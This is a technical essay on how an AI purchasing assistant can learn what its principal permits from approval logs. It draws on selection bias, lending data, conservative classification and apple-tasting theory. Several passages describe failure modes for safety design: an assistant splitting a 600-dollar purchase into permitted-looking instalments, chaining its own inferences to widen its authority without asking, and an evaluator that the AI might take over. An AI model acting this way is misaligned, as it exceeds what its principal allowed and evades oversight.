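Weighting cannot estimate how many subscriptions the principal would permit, even if the propensities are known exactly. Subscriptions have a propensity of zero, so the log would contain no approved subscriptions to weight, whether the principal would permit all 1,000 or none. The proof that weighting is unbiased divides by the propensity e(x), so it requires every permitted act to have some chance of selection. Statisticians call this condition positivity, or overlap.

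De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption when people's predictions determine which outcomes get recorded. The cases that look clearest to the people deciding never enter the data, so a model trained on the remaining cases can predict their outcomes only by extrapolating.

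De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' judgment to fill in missing outcomes. Where experts almost always make the same decision, they use that decision as the correct label. They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff choose which calls to investigate. The data show whether a child was later placed outside the home only for investigated calls. In a partly simulated version, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on calls that staff had confidently and correctly screened out, and adding the expert labels corrected this. On the real data, the added labels made no difference to the model's overall performance.

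This solution would be a mistake for the purchasing assistant. Hotline staff have expertise in recognising risk, so their agreement is some evidence about the child. The assistant has no comparable expertise in what the principal wants.

### What recent methods assume about overlap

Research since 2025 handles weak overlap better but still requires some overlap. In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) calculate how many examples a learner needs when the labelled ones are a biased selection. They measure overlap by a number r, where every relevant set of acts must be at least r times as common among the labelled examples as among all permitted acts. The number of approvals needed then grows in proportion to 1/r, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

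In the office example, equipment makes up about 31% of the permitted purchases of supplies and equipment but only 0.9% of the approvals. This makes r about 0.03, so the assistant could need roughly 35 times as many approvals as it would if the approvals were a random sample of permitted acts. If the principal would permit even one kind of subscription, r is zero and no number of approvals is enough. Mansouri and Ben-David give an extreme example in which every labelled example is the same case and the problem has no solution.

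Mansouri and Ben-David's learning rule selects, from the candidate rules that cover every approved act, the one that covers the fewest unlabelled acts. For the original four purchases, it would usually set the limit at or just above 50 dollars. The guarantee also requires that one of the candidate rules is exactly right, which excludes a principal who sometimes approves and sometimes refuses the same request. They prove that if the approvals and the unlabelled acts come as two separate samples, a principal who approves an identical request nine times in ten can produce the same data as one who approves it one time in ten. An assistant that knows its propensities can avoid this problem by comparing the number of approvals with the number of opportunities.

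In *PUe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate unknown propensities by training a neural network to predict which cases have labels, with a penalty that discourages it from giving labelled cases a propensity near one and all others a propensity near zero. They then rescale the inverse-propensity weights to add up to one, which cancels any error that multiplies every propensity by the same factor. Adding this correction to four existing methods raised accuracy by 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points on images of handwritten digits with biased labels, and by 0.9 to 3.0 points on small photographs. On data from an Alzheimer's disease study, the gains were 0.2 to 1.8 points, and some were smaller than the variation between runs.

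The method assumes that every positive case has a propensity above zero, and Wang and colleagues warn that the bias can become large when a wrong propensity estimate is close to zero. The method also assumes that the overall share of positive cases is known. For the assistant, that is the share of all acts the principal would permit, which is part of what it is trying to learn.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, correct the bias using a confidence score for each labelled case, which estimates the probability that a case like it is positive. Dividing the chance that such a case is labelled by this probability gives its propensity. In their main experiments, they drew 5,000 training cases from each of six datasets and labelled only 25 to 100 of the positive ones, favouring some kinds over others. They measured the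 AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUC was 0.864 with confidence scores, 0.837 without them, and 0.801 for a model that treated every unlabelled case as negative. On a diabetes dataset, treating every unlabelled case as negative did just as well as the new method.

Kumagai and colleagues mostly obtained the confidence scores in their experiments from a classifier trained on 10,000 separate cases with both positive and negative labels. The assistant could easily attach a confidence score to each of its proposals, but its scores would come from a worse source, the same estimate that decided what to propose. An error in that estimate would distort both the selection and the correction. The method tolerates scores that are consistently too high or too low, as long as their order is right. It still assumes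 a propensity above zero for practically every positive case, so it can't help with subscriptions.

### Evidence from lending

Lenders face a similar problem, because they see whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this kind of data, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

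*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this difficulty at a company that wanted to improve its small loans. If a new model rejected an applicant a loan officer had accepted, the company could check whether that person had repaid. If the model accepted an applicant the officer had rejected, the company had no repayment record to check. The best it could do was calculate a range by assuming first that all of these applicants would repay and then that all would default. The 43% and 77% in the office example come from the same reasoning. D'Amour also explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that records from two different lending policies can narrow the range. Similarly, records from a second assistant that does propose subscriptions to the same principal would help the first assistant narrow its range.

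*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise reports a range when the decision-maker may have seen information missing from the data. It replaces the range with a single figure by assuming that the recorded attributes account for the selection and that overlap is strict.

Lending data can also show how well the corrections work, because a few lenders have accepted some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data on small loans in Spain from the company Monedo. The data covered 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones, and 1,967 that Monedo had approved at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Among the accepted borrowers, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% of those accepted at random.

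Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on the accepted applications, with various corrections, and tested them on the random group. The last column below gives the rate of bad loans among the applicants each model rated safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
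| Reweight the accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Infer labels for selected rejected applicants | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Reweighting hardly helped. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that a reweighted sample still consists only of accepted applicants, so it has no examples of the kinds of applicants the lender always rejected. Their own method, in the last row, first discards the rejected applicants who are most and least similar to the accepted ones. A simple model then labels the remaining cases it can predict with the most confidence, and a stronger model learns from the enlarged sample. The first step contributed most of the improvement. In a simulation where they knew the true outcomes, the method recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to selection.

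Labeling every rejected applicant as bad was by far the worst method, and it is the lending equivalent of counting every unproposed act as refused.

Selection did more damage to the lender's estimate of its model's performance. When Kozodoi and colleagues predicted the model's AUC from accepted applicants alone, the typical error was 0.123, and with reweighting it was 0.128. The error fell to 0.011 when they included the rejected applicants and randomly assigned each one an outcome, with probabilities based on that person's risk score. An assistant that checks its inferred boundary only against its own past approvals is likely to be similarly overconfident, and it may have no equivalent of the risk scores to correct its estimate of the boundary's accuracy.

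The comparison with lending has limits. A lender has an application from everyone it rejects, while an agent seldom records the acts it considered and dropped, let alone those it never considered. Rejected applicants are also worse risks on average, because the lender's scoring model predicts risk with some accuracy. The assistant, however, may never have proposed a subscription because no task called for one. Finally, an approval can depend on how the agent asks, whereas a lender observes a default after making the loan.

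The assistant has one advantage over Monedo, which had to risk money to learn about the applicants it normally rejected. The assistant can learn about subscriptions by proposing one, and if the principal refuses, they lose only the time it took to answer.

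## Rules for extending permission cautiously from approved acts

Until the assistant has asked about subscriptions, it needs a rule for what it may buy. The strictest rule that still allows anything new is to act without asking only if every hypothesis consistent with the record permits the act, and otherwise to ask the principal. To apply this rule, the assistant needs a list of the hypotheses it considers possible, but no prior probabilities or propensities.

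### The smallest consistent set

Suppose the principal has approved a $20 purchase for one recipient, a $35 purchase for two recipients and a $50 purchase for one recipient. Suppose also that the permitted set is a rectangle, so that the principal allows any purchase whose price falls in one range and whose number of recipients falls in another.

Many rectangles contain all three approvals. The smallest runs from 20 to 50 dollars and from one to two recipients, and it lies inside all the others. Every consistent hypothesis therefore permits (45, 2), so the assistant can go ahead, although the principal has never approved more than 35 dollars for two people. The assistant refers (60, 1) to the principal because some consistent rectangles stop at 50 dollars. It also refers (15, 1), which looks harmless, because some start at 20 dollars. An assistant that also assumes that cheaper purchases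 are always acceptable can drop the lower price limit.

Learning theorists call this the closure algorithm. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) defines it as accepting a case only if every consistent hypothesis accepts it. The algorithm suits classes that are closed under intersection, where the overlap of any two sets in the class is also in the class. For example, the overlap of two rectangles is a rectangle, so the overlap of all the consistent rectangles is also a rectangle, and it is the smallest consistent one.

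Refusals do not affect the result, as *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) points out. A refusal at (90, 1) rules out some large rectangles but does not change the smallest one. A log that omits refusals therefore does not change what this assistant may do, although it badly misled the Bayesian assistant described earlier. Refusals can still reveal errors, because if the principal refuses (45, 2), no rectangle fits the record, and the assistant knows that one of the answers or its assumption about the shape was wrong.

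### Why selection causes no overreach here

The proof that the smallest rectangle stays within the permitted set takes four steps:

1. The permitted set is a rectangle, by assumption.
2. It contains every approved act, because the approvals are correct.
3. It is therefore one of the rectangles consistent with the record.
4. The smallest rectangle lies inside every consistent rectangle, so it lies inside the permitted set.

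No step of the proof depends on how the assistant chose its proposals, and Hanneke's general version also holds for any sequence of examples. The smallest rectangle contains only permitted acts even if the assistant proposed nothing but ink, or read a message about the card bill that it no longer remembers. Selection does affect how much of the permitted set the rectangle covers. If the principal would allow 600 dollars and the assistant never proposed more than 50, it will ask needlessly about every amount in between.

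Random sampling matters only for a promise about coverage. Hanneke proves that after m random examples the expected error is at most (21d + 34)/m, where d measures how flexible the class is and equals 4 for rectangles with two features. For rectangles, a simple count gives a better figure. Draw n + 1 permitted purchases at random and set one of them aside, also at random. It falls outside the smallest rectangle around the rest only if it alone determined one of the four sides, and at most four purchases can do that. So

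P(next permitted purchase falls outside) ≤ 4/(n + 1)

After 79 approvals, the assistant would ask needlessly about at most 5% of permitted purchases. An assistant that picked its own 79 proposals can't rely on this figure, because its next task may call for something unlike any of them.

The closure algorithm also works when a log mixes the principal's approvals with acts that the software allowed on its own, which is a common fault. Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in an Echo Chamber*, study a learner that receives either the true label or a replay of one of its own earlier decisions, and can't tell which. A replayed "yes" doesn't expand the closure algorithm's boundary, because the act was already inside an earlier, smaller one, and the algorithm ignores a replayed "no".

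This protection can lead the cautious learner to make many more mistakes, all of them needless questions. If the limit could be any of N values, a learner that sees only true labels can find it with a number of mistakes proportional to log N. With replays, the number can grow in proportion to N, and Dmitriev and colleagues prove that no learner can do substantially better. For 1,000 possible limits, that means roughly a thousand mistakes instead of ten.

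### What breaks the guarantee

Suppose the principal, in a hurry, approves a 400-dollar purchase for one person that they would have refused on reflection. The rectangle then extends to 400 dollars and covers (390, 2) as well. Because the rectangle never shrinks, the risk that it includes a mistaken approval grows with the number of approvals. If each approval independently has a 1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 approvals is 63%. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) makes the general point that a learner can't treat positive examples as perfectly safe when labels are noisy. The assistant could wait for two approvals at or above a price before extending its boundary that far. This would protect against a single mistake, but not against a principal who habitually clicks yes. How often people do that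 would have to be measured from the records of deployed agents.

The assumed class can also be wrong. A principal might allow more than 40 dollars only when the purchase is for one person. All three approvals fit this rule, but (45, 2) breaks it. The rectangle contains (45, 2) only because the assistant assumed that the two limits were independent.

A richer class avoids this error but permits less. Suppose, looking at price alone, that the principal might allow two separate ranges, such as small purchases and a regular monthly bill. After approvals at 20, 35 and 50 dollars, one consistent hypothesis leaves out everything between 20 and 35, and another leaves out everything between 35 and 50. The strict rule then permits only the three exact amounts. Dmitriev and colleagues use this class, the union of two intervals, as their example of a class not closed under intersection. Sharma and Sun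 cite a theorem by Natarajan that a learner that must choose its answer from the class can avoid false positives altogether only if a smallest consistent hypothesis always exists and the class is not too flexible. The assistant can therefore go beyond exact repeats only because of what it assumes about the principal, and more approvals can't replace that assumption.

A missing feature is harder to notice. The three approved purchases were all one-off orders, so the assistant had no reason to record whether a purchase renews. A 30-dollar monthly subscription for one person then falls in the middle of the rectangle. If the assistant had recorded renewal as a third feature, all three approvals would have had the same value for it, and the assistant would have referred the subscription to the principal. But if the assistant recorded everything it can observe, nearly every purchase would be new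 in some respect. With 50 independent numerical features and purchases drawn at random, the hundredth purchase would fall outside the earlier range on at least one feature with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

### One-class learning and the tightness setting

One-class learning, which needs only the approved acts, doesn't assume that principals think in rectangles. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, review the main methods. The best known, support vector data description, puts the smallest possible sphere around the examples, with the option of leaving some of them outside. It chooses the centre and the radius R that minimize

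R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

Here n is the number of examples, and ξᵢ is zero for an example inside the sphere and grows with its distance outside. The setting ν controls how tightly the boundary fits by limiting the share of genuine examples it rejects (*Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, 2020), so at ν = 0.1 at most a tenth of the approved purchases fall outside. A related method, the one-class support vector machine, separates the examples from the origin with a plane. In both methods, a mathematical transformation called a kernel lets the boundary bend. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) describes an older, simpler method that draws a small ball around each example and accepts anything inside one of the balls.

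Unlike the smallest rectangle, a sphere that leaves out a few extreme examples has some protection against a mistaken approval. But the four-step proof for rectangles has no equivalent for spheres. The intersection of two spheres is not always a sphere, so the smallest sphere containing the examples need not lie inside every other sphere that contains them.

The result also depends on the units, and the approvals don't determine which units are right. The smallest circle enclosing (20, 1), (35, 2) and (50, 1) has its centre at (35, 1) and a radius of 15. It therefore permits a 35-dollar purchase for 15 recipients, although the principal has never approved more than two. If the assistant measures prices in tens of dollars, the radius becomes 1.5 and the circle permits at most two recipients.

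The proposal policy also affects the boundary. Khan and Madden report that support vector data description works poorly when some regions hold many more examples than others, because it starts to reject genuine examples from the sparse regions. An assistant that has bought ink a hundred times and a chair once may therefore treat the chair as an outlier, even though the principal approved it.

To choose ν, a developer would like to know the rates of both needless asking and overreach. The developer can estimate needless asking, for acts like those already proposed, by holding back some approvals and checking how many the boundary rejects. But Khan and Madden explain that without negative examples, nobody can estimate overreach, which is how many outsiders the boundary accepts. For example, a boundary drawn around everything up to 1,000 dollars would accept every held-back approval.

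Some researchers generate artificial outliers by scattering random points in and around the examples, then count how many the boundary accepts. Khan and Madden describe this count as an estimate of how much of the space the boundary encloses. It does not measure how many of the enclosed acts the principal would refuse. If a developer treats the random points as refusals, the assistant will again assume that acts it never proposed are forbidden. Even a few real refusals would be more informative, so the refusals that the closure algorithm ignores are worth keeping for this purpose.

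### Reach as a distance from an approved act

Engineers who tune machines or medical devices often need to try new settings without trying a dangerous one. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, starts from settings known to be safe and works outward. One of their tests was on spinal cord stimulation. Each trial returns a number, such as the patient's comfort, which must stay above a threshold h. The algorithm also assumes a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the number can change per unit of distance. If setting x has the value f(x), then any other setting x′ satisfies

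f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L × distance(x, x′)

Every setting within a distance of (f(x) − h)/L is therefore safe. (With noisy measurements, SafeOpt uses a lower estimate of f(x).)

Suppose the principal rated each purchase from 0 to 100 and wanted to block any that scored below 50. If the 50-dollar purchase scores 80, and the score falls by at most 2 points per extra dollar, the safety margin is 30 points, so the reach is 15 dollars. The assistant can then make purchases of up to 65 dollars without asking. A score of 52 would reduce the reach to one dollar.

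Real principals mostly answer yes or no. A yes shows only that the score is at least 50, and if it is exactly 50, the reach is zero. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) compares numerical and yes-or-no feedback for a safety score that changes in a straight line. A few numerical readings, even noisy ones, settle almost every case. With yes-or-no labels, even error-free ones, everything between the known safe cases and the known unsafe ones stays uncertain. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, therefore returns to the strict rule and acts only where every safety function consistent with the labels rates the action safe.

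An extra assumption can restore some of each approval's reach. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) assumes that every labelled example clears the threshold by at least a fixed amount γ, which gives a radius of γ/L. If this principal approved only purchases that scored 60 or more, each approval would extend 5 dollars further. But the record of approvals can't confirm this 10-point margin, and an agent that proposes whatever it thinks it can get approved has reason to doubt it.

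The assistant must also avoid treating its own inferences as new approvals. If each purchase it inferred was allowed let it spend another 5 dollars the next time, it could go from 50 to 100 dollars in ten steps without ever asking. In Khosravani's method, a case that the program labelled by inference can join the record, but it carries a smaller guaranteed margin, usually zero. Khosravani proves that adding such cases doesn't change the set of consistent hypotheses.

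The Lipschitz constant is a weak point too. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that this safety-critical setting is typically unknown, and that a worst-case value is usually so large that the safe set can't expand. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that, to their knowledge, all implementations of SafeOpt and its variants had used rules of thumb for their error estimates, and this voids the safety guarantee. Their own variant avoids one of SafeOpt's hardest assumptions but still needs the Lipschitz constant, as does the more recent *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026).

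For permissions, a suitable constant L may not exist. A principal who readily approves a 99-dollar purchase may refuse one for 101 dollars because the larger purchase needs a manager's signature. The assistant can't discover that jump from approvals below 50 dollars, so estimating L from its own record has the same selection problem as estimating the limit.

### Conservative concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a looser form of caution for systems that have no well-defined class of hypotheses. In his example, someone wants an AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat and shows it some burritos and some other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might admit a burrito containing botulinum toxin, because no example taught the AI to exclude poison. Adding a poisoned burrito as a negative example helps with that poison but perhaps not with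 the next. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI learn a concept that is simple and as narrow as possible while still allowing a new burrito that differs slightly from the old ones. Because the ordinary burritos in the examples happen not to be poisonous, such a concept might exclude dangers that nobody thought to list.

For the purchasing assistant, "anything under 1,000 dollars" is a simple rule that fits the approvals, and "exactly these three purchases" is a narrow one. The rectangle is a compromise between them. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them instead of inventing a new way to assemble food. If an unusual step seems much better than the alternatives, the system can flag it for the user to check. An assistant organising an office lunch could order the sandwiches itself and flag only the contract with a new venue.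 This uses the principal's attention more efficiently than asking about the whole plan, if the assistant can recognise unusual steps.

Yudkowsky also raises the main worry about the proposal, that a powerful search may find a bad case even inside a narrow set. Suppose the assistant wants a 600-dollar coffee machine and discovers that the seller accepts twelve payments of 50 dollars. Each payment is inside the rectangle. The feature that matters, the total, was missing from the record because no earlier purchase had been paid for in instalments.

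Searching harder also makes an assistant more likely to encounter rare exceptions. If one in 10,000 acts inside the boundary is harmful, an assistant that picks ordinary acts will seldom encounter one, but an assistant that compares 100,000 candidates will almost certainly have a harmful act among them, and will choose it if harmful acts score best on its goal. Approvals of ordinary proposals are therefore poor evidence about the acts a much harder search would find.

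Christiano (2016), in a comment on the burrito proposal, questioned whether conservatism needs separate work. He distinguished two situations. In the first, people hope the AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intended, and Christiano felt hopeless about that. In the second, a burrito is whatever some actual evaluation process would accept given enough time, and the only concern is that the AI might make mistakes. In this second situation, a learner that can form the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn a high reward by producing only definite burritos, so ordinary training will make it cautious without anyone designing a conservative concept for it.

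Yudkowsky replied that this seemed to require an evaluator that the AI could not take over and that would recognise poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the evaluator might need to be only modestly more capable than the AI. If it checked about 1% of cases, it could spend perhaps 50 times as many resources on each one as the AI did. He agreed that simply asking the evaluator to judge the burrito would not be enough, and called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

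Permission resembles the second situation, because the principal decides what is permitted and is available to ask. But Christiano's argument depends on the learner losing reward when it goes wrong. An assistant trained only on answers to its own proposals is never penalized for kinds of acts it hasn't proposed, so its training doesn't teach it to be cautious about them. The argument would be much stronger if the principal reviewed a random 1% of the purchases the assistant made without asking, at least for mistakes that the principal can notice and reverse. Where a single mistake would do too much harm, an explicit conservative rule is worth having before any such training.

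### What caution costs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports that when examples are drawn at random and the true rule is among the hypotheses, the strict rule requires the fewest questions of any rule that never makes an error. To ask fewer questions, an assistant must therefore either assume more about the principal or accept some risk of overreach.

An assistant that extends permission cautiously can need to ask only rarely. Suppose only an upper price limit matters, the principal would permit all of the next 100 purchases, and their prices arrive in random order. The assistant asks only when a purchase costs more than every earlier one, which happens on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 times, or about five.

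Coverage can also vary greatly with the choice of examples. Khosravani tested the agreement rule on 10,000 photographs, using features from a network already trained on similar images. With 50 photographs labelled, the rule could settle 80% of the photographs when the program chose the 50 to have as many close neighbours as possible, 51% when it chose them at random, and 14% when it spread them as far apart as possible.

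Accepting a little risk requires a prior again. Suppose a question takes 50 cents' worth of the principal's time and an unwanted purchase causes 20 dollars' worth of trouble. The assistant should then ask whenever the chance of a refusal is above 2.5%. For the original four approvals, all at or below 50 dollars, the uniform prior used earlier lets it spend up to about 74 dollars without asking, and the log-uniform prior up to about 54. The strict rule's limit is 50 dollars under either prior. Requiring the assistant to ask about purchases between 50 and 74 dollars leads to some needless questions if the uniform prior is reasonable, but prevents overreach if that prior is too generous.

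However, frequent prompts lead to careless approvals, and the closure algorithm isn't reliable when approvals are careless. A strict rule with a long list of features could therefore undermine its own guarantee by prompting too often. Strictness makes most sense for acts that are hard to undo, with a short list of features that matter to the principal.

If the assistant drops an uncertain act instead of asking about it, the principal sees fewer prompts but loses the benefit of acts they would have permitted, and the boundary never moves. Bennett and colleagues consider a milder version, in which an agent pursues its task and asks only when it happens to reach an uncertain case. They could give no useful guarantee of how quickly the uncertainty would shrink, because nothing leads the agent towards the cases it needs to learn about. SABRE instead spends part of its time seeking out uncertain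 cases, while taking only actions it already knows to be safe, and asks for labels afterwards.

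## Choosing proposals in order to learn where the boundary lies

So far, the assistant has chosen proposals to complete its tasks and learned about the permitted set only as a by-product. It could instead choose some proposals to learn what is permitted. A helpful assistant normally makes proposals it expects to be approved, but it learns almost nothing from an answer it can already predict, so these proposals would look different.

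### How much one answer teaches

Suppose the assistant expects the principal to approve a proposal with probability p, and the principal's answers always match the permitted set. Information theory gives the average amount that the assistant learns from the answer, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss reveals one bit. With the uniform prior used earlier, four approvals at or below 50 dollars leave every limit from 50 to 1,000 dollars equally likely, so each probability of approval corresponds to a price.

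| Price | Chance of approval | Bits learned on average | Bits from a yes | Bits from a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $525 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $145 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| $78.50 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 5.06 |
| $59.50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| $40 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Cannot happen |

A refusal at $59.50 would narrow the range of possible limits from $950 to $9.50, but the assistant expects a refusal only once in a hundred tries. An approval would narrow the range only to $940.50. The assistant learns nothing about the limit from a $40 purchase, however often it makes one.

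The fastest way to find the limit with yes-or-no questions is to halve the range each time. The assistant first asks about $525, then about $762.50 after a yes or $287.50 after a no. Seven questions cut the $950 range to about $7.40. If the assistant asked only about purchases with a 97% chance of approval, it would need at least 34 questions on average to locate the limit within $10.

Halving produces many refusals. A principal with a limit of 60 dollars would turn down six of the seven proposals, so an assistant whose developer rewarded a high approval rate would learn not to make them.

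With these questions, the result also depends less on the prior than it did in the earlier calculations. An assistant with the log-uniform prior would start at about 224 dollars instead of 525, but once the answers place the limit between 57 and 65 dollars, the choice of prior hardly matters.

If the principal carelessly gives the wrong answer one time in ten, even the best question yields only 0.53 bits of information. Suppose a principal with a limit of 60 dollars absent-mindedly approves the 525-dollar proposal, then correctly refuses the next six. The assistant concludes that the limit lies between 525 and 533 dollars. A run of refusals just after a surprising approval is therefore a good reason to ask about the approved proposal again. The assistant's probabilities can also be wrong, and in one simulation of permission learning, asking about the most uncertain cases did no better than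 asking about cases chosen at random.

### Apple tasting

Learning theorists have studied a related problem called apple tasting. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a learner looks at apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Spam filters work under similar conditions, because users seldom check the messages that a filter has hidden.

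Raman and colleagues count the mistakes that the best learner makes over T apples in the worst case, assuming that some rule in a known class labels every apple correctly. They prove that this number must either stay below a constant, grow like the square root of T, or grow in proportion to T.

The constant rate holds for any finite class, such as whole-dollar spending limits up to $1,000. It also holds if the principal permits every seller except one, because the assistant can buy from any seller until its single mistake reveals which one is forbidden.

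If the principal permits exactly one seller out of an unlimited number, the number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of chances to buy. Suppose there are 10,000 chances, and the assistant passes over each seller 100 times before trying it once. At most 100 sellers come up often enough to be tried, so the assistant makes at most 100 wrong purchases. It also passes over the permitted seller at most 100 times, so it makes no more than 200 mistakes in all. A learner that saw the right answer every time would need to make only one mistake. The other mistakes happen because the assistant gets no feedback when it passes over a seller.

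The linear rate can arise even for a spending limit, if an opponent can set prices to any fraction of a dollar. The opponent keeps choosing a price that the earlier answers neither permit nor rule out, so the assistant does no better than guessing.

The learners that Raman and colleagues analyse choose partly at random. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, prove that deterministic learners fall into the same three groups, with somewhat worse bounds. The difference grows when no rule fits perfectly. If the best rule is wrong k times in T rounds, the number of mistakes in the middle group grows roughly like k + √T for a random learner and √(kT) for a deterministic one. With 10,000 rounds and 100 exceptions, these expressions come to 200 and 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Some randomness in an agent's proposals can therefore help when the principal is inconsistent.

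### When the learner chooses the cases

An agent usually has some choice over which act it considers next. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study a learner that has this kind of choice. The learner receives a list of n cases at the start. In each round it picks a case and predicts yes or no, and it sees the correct label only if it predicted yes. The game ends when it has made a prediction for every case.

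Devale and colleagues prove that four rates are possible, and three properties of the class of rules determine which one applies:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of acts for which the principal's answers could come out in every possible combination. If it is infinite, there are always more acts whose answers reveal nothing about one another.
- The star number is the size of the largest group of acts in which the principal might refuse everything, or might permit any single act and refuse the rest. It describes how many fruitless trials may come before the one success.
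- The self-directed dimension is the number of mistakes that a learner cannot avoid when it chooses the order and sees every correct answer.

| Mistakes on n acts | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Star number and self-directed dimension are finite | A single spending limit |
| Growing, but no faster than log n | Star number is finite, self-directed dimension is infinite | A class that the paper constructs for the purpose |
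| About √n | VC dimension is finite, star number is infinite | One permitted seller among any number |
| Proportional to n | VC dimension is infinite | Answers that follow no pattern |

When the assistant chooses the order of its proposals, the mistake rate for learning a spending limit goes from the worst to the best. The assistant starts with the cheapest purchase on the list and works upwards until the principal refuses one, then marks everything more expensive as forbidden. It makes at most one mistake, however long the list is and however close together the prices are.

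Choosing the order helps much less with sellers. Suppose the list has 100 sellers with 100 possible orders each, and the principal permits one seller or none. Trying a wrong seller is always a mistake, but stopping too early may mean losing 100 permitted orders. Devale and colleagues prove a lower bound that comes to 66 mistakes on average for this list, whatever strategy the assistant uses.

The constant rate for a spending limit also depends on the principal answering consistently. If no rule in the class fits all the answers, then even a learner that chooses the order of its proposals may make about √n more mistakes than the best rule does.

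### Why asking first is different

In apple tasting, an agent acts first and finds out afterwards whether it was right, so a wrong yes does the harm because the taster has already bitten into the rotten apple. An assistant that asks before buying has bought nothing when the principal refuses, so a refused proposal only interrupts the principal. An approved proposal causes the same interruption, whereas tasting a good apple has no downside.

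*Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) brings the model closer by allowing a penalty for correct checks too, as when a card company investigates a payment that turns out to be fraudulent. Grant and Leslie contrast apple tasting with selective sampling, where the learner has to classify every case and incurs a penalty for seeing a label. Selective sampling belongs to active learning, the study of programs that choose which labels to request. The halving questions go further. They are membership queries, in which the learner names any case it likes and someone who knows the answer says whether it belongs to the set.

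The best strategy depends on which of these costs applies. At the earlier rates of 50 cents for a question and $20 for an unwanted purchase, halving costs $3.50. If the assistant made the same purchases without asking and the limit was $60, six of them would be unwanted and cost $120. Working upwards in $10 steps takes up to 95 questions but leads to at most one refusal. An assistant that treats refusals as failures will therefore work upwards even when halving would cost less.

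Apple tasting still describes part of the problem, because an assistant that drops an act learns nothing about it. It also fits an agent that has a standing permission and a principal who reliably complains about each unwanted act.

### Beliefs that the agent stops testing

If the assistant wrongly believes that the principal forbids something, it doesn't propose it, so the principal has no chance to correct the belief. Suppose the assistant buys in 100 categories, the principal would permit 60% of the purchases in each, and the assistant gives up on a category if the principal refuses its first two proposals there. The probability of two refusals is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the assistant abandons about 16 categories and never learns that the principal would have approved most purchases in them.

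The organization theorists Jerker Denrell and James March called this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. The lasting errors are mostly overcautious, because the assistant finds out when lucky early approvals have misled it, as long as it keeps asking. If the principal happens to approve the first two proposals in a category where most are unwelcome, the assistant proposes more and soon gets refusals.

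One remedy is to make how often the agent proposes something depend on its uncertainty. Grant and Leslie study Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. An assistant that gives subscriptions a 5% chance of being permitted would then propose one at about 1 in 20 opportunities. Grant and Leslie prove that with d features the average extra loss over T rounds grows no faster than about √(dT log T). But Thompson sampling doesn't help if the agent has become certain, or if it never thinks of a kind of act.

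The opposite belief, that the principal permits something, can also persist after it stops being true. In apple tasting, the learner discovers this kind of error by tasting the apple. An assistant that buys without asking gets no such feedback. The principal may notice the charge on a card bill weeks later or not at all, and silence isn't approval. Suppose the principal's limit falls from 600 dollars to 60 after a change of job. The assistant keeps buying 300-dollar items, and its record contains no refusals.

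Occasionally asking at random, even about acts that seem safe, limits the damage. If the assistant asks before 5% of the purchases it considers permitted, it will discover the change on average at the twentieth purchase, after making 19 unwanted ones. Raising the rate to 20% reduces the average number of unwanted purchases to four. The rate should therefore depend on how much harm the agent could do before the next check, and a fixed 5% would be far too low for acts that nobody can undo.

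### Asking a mentor when unsure

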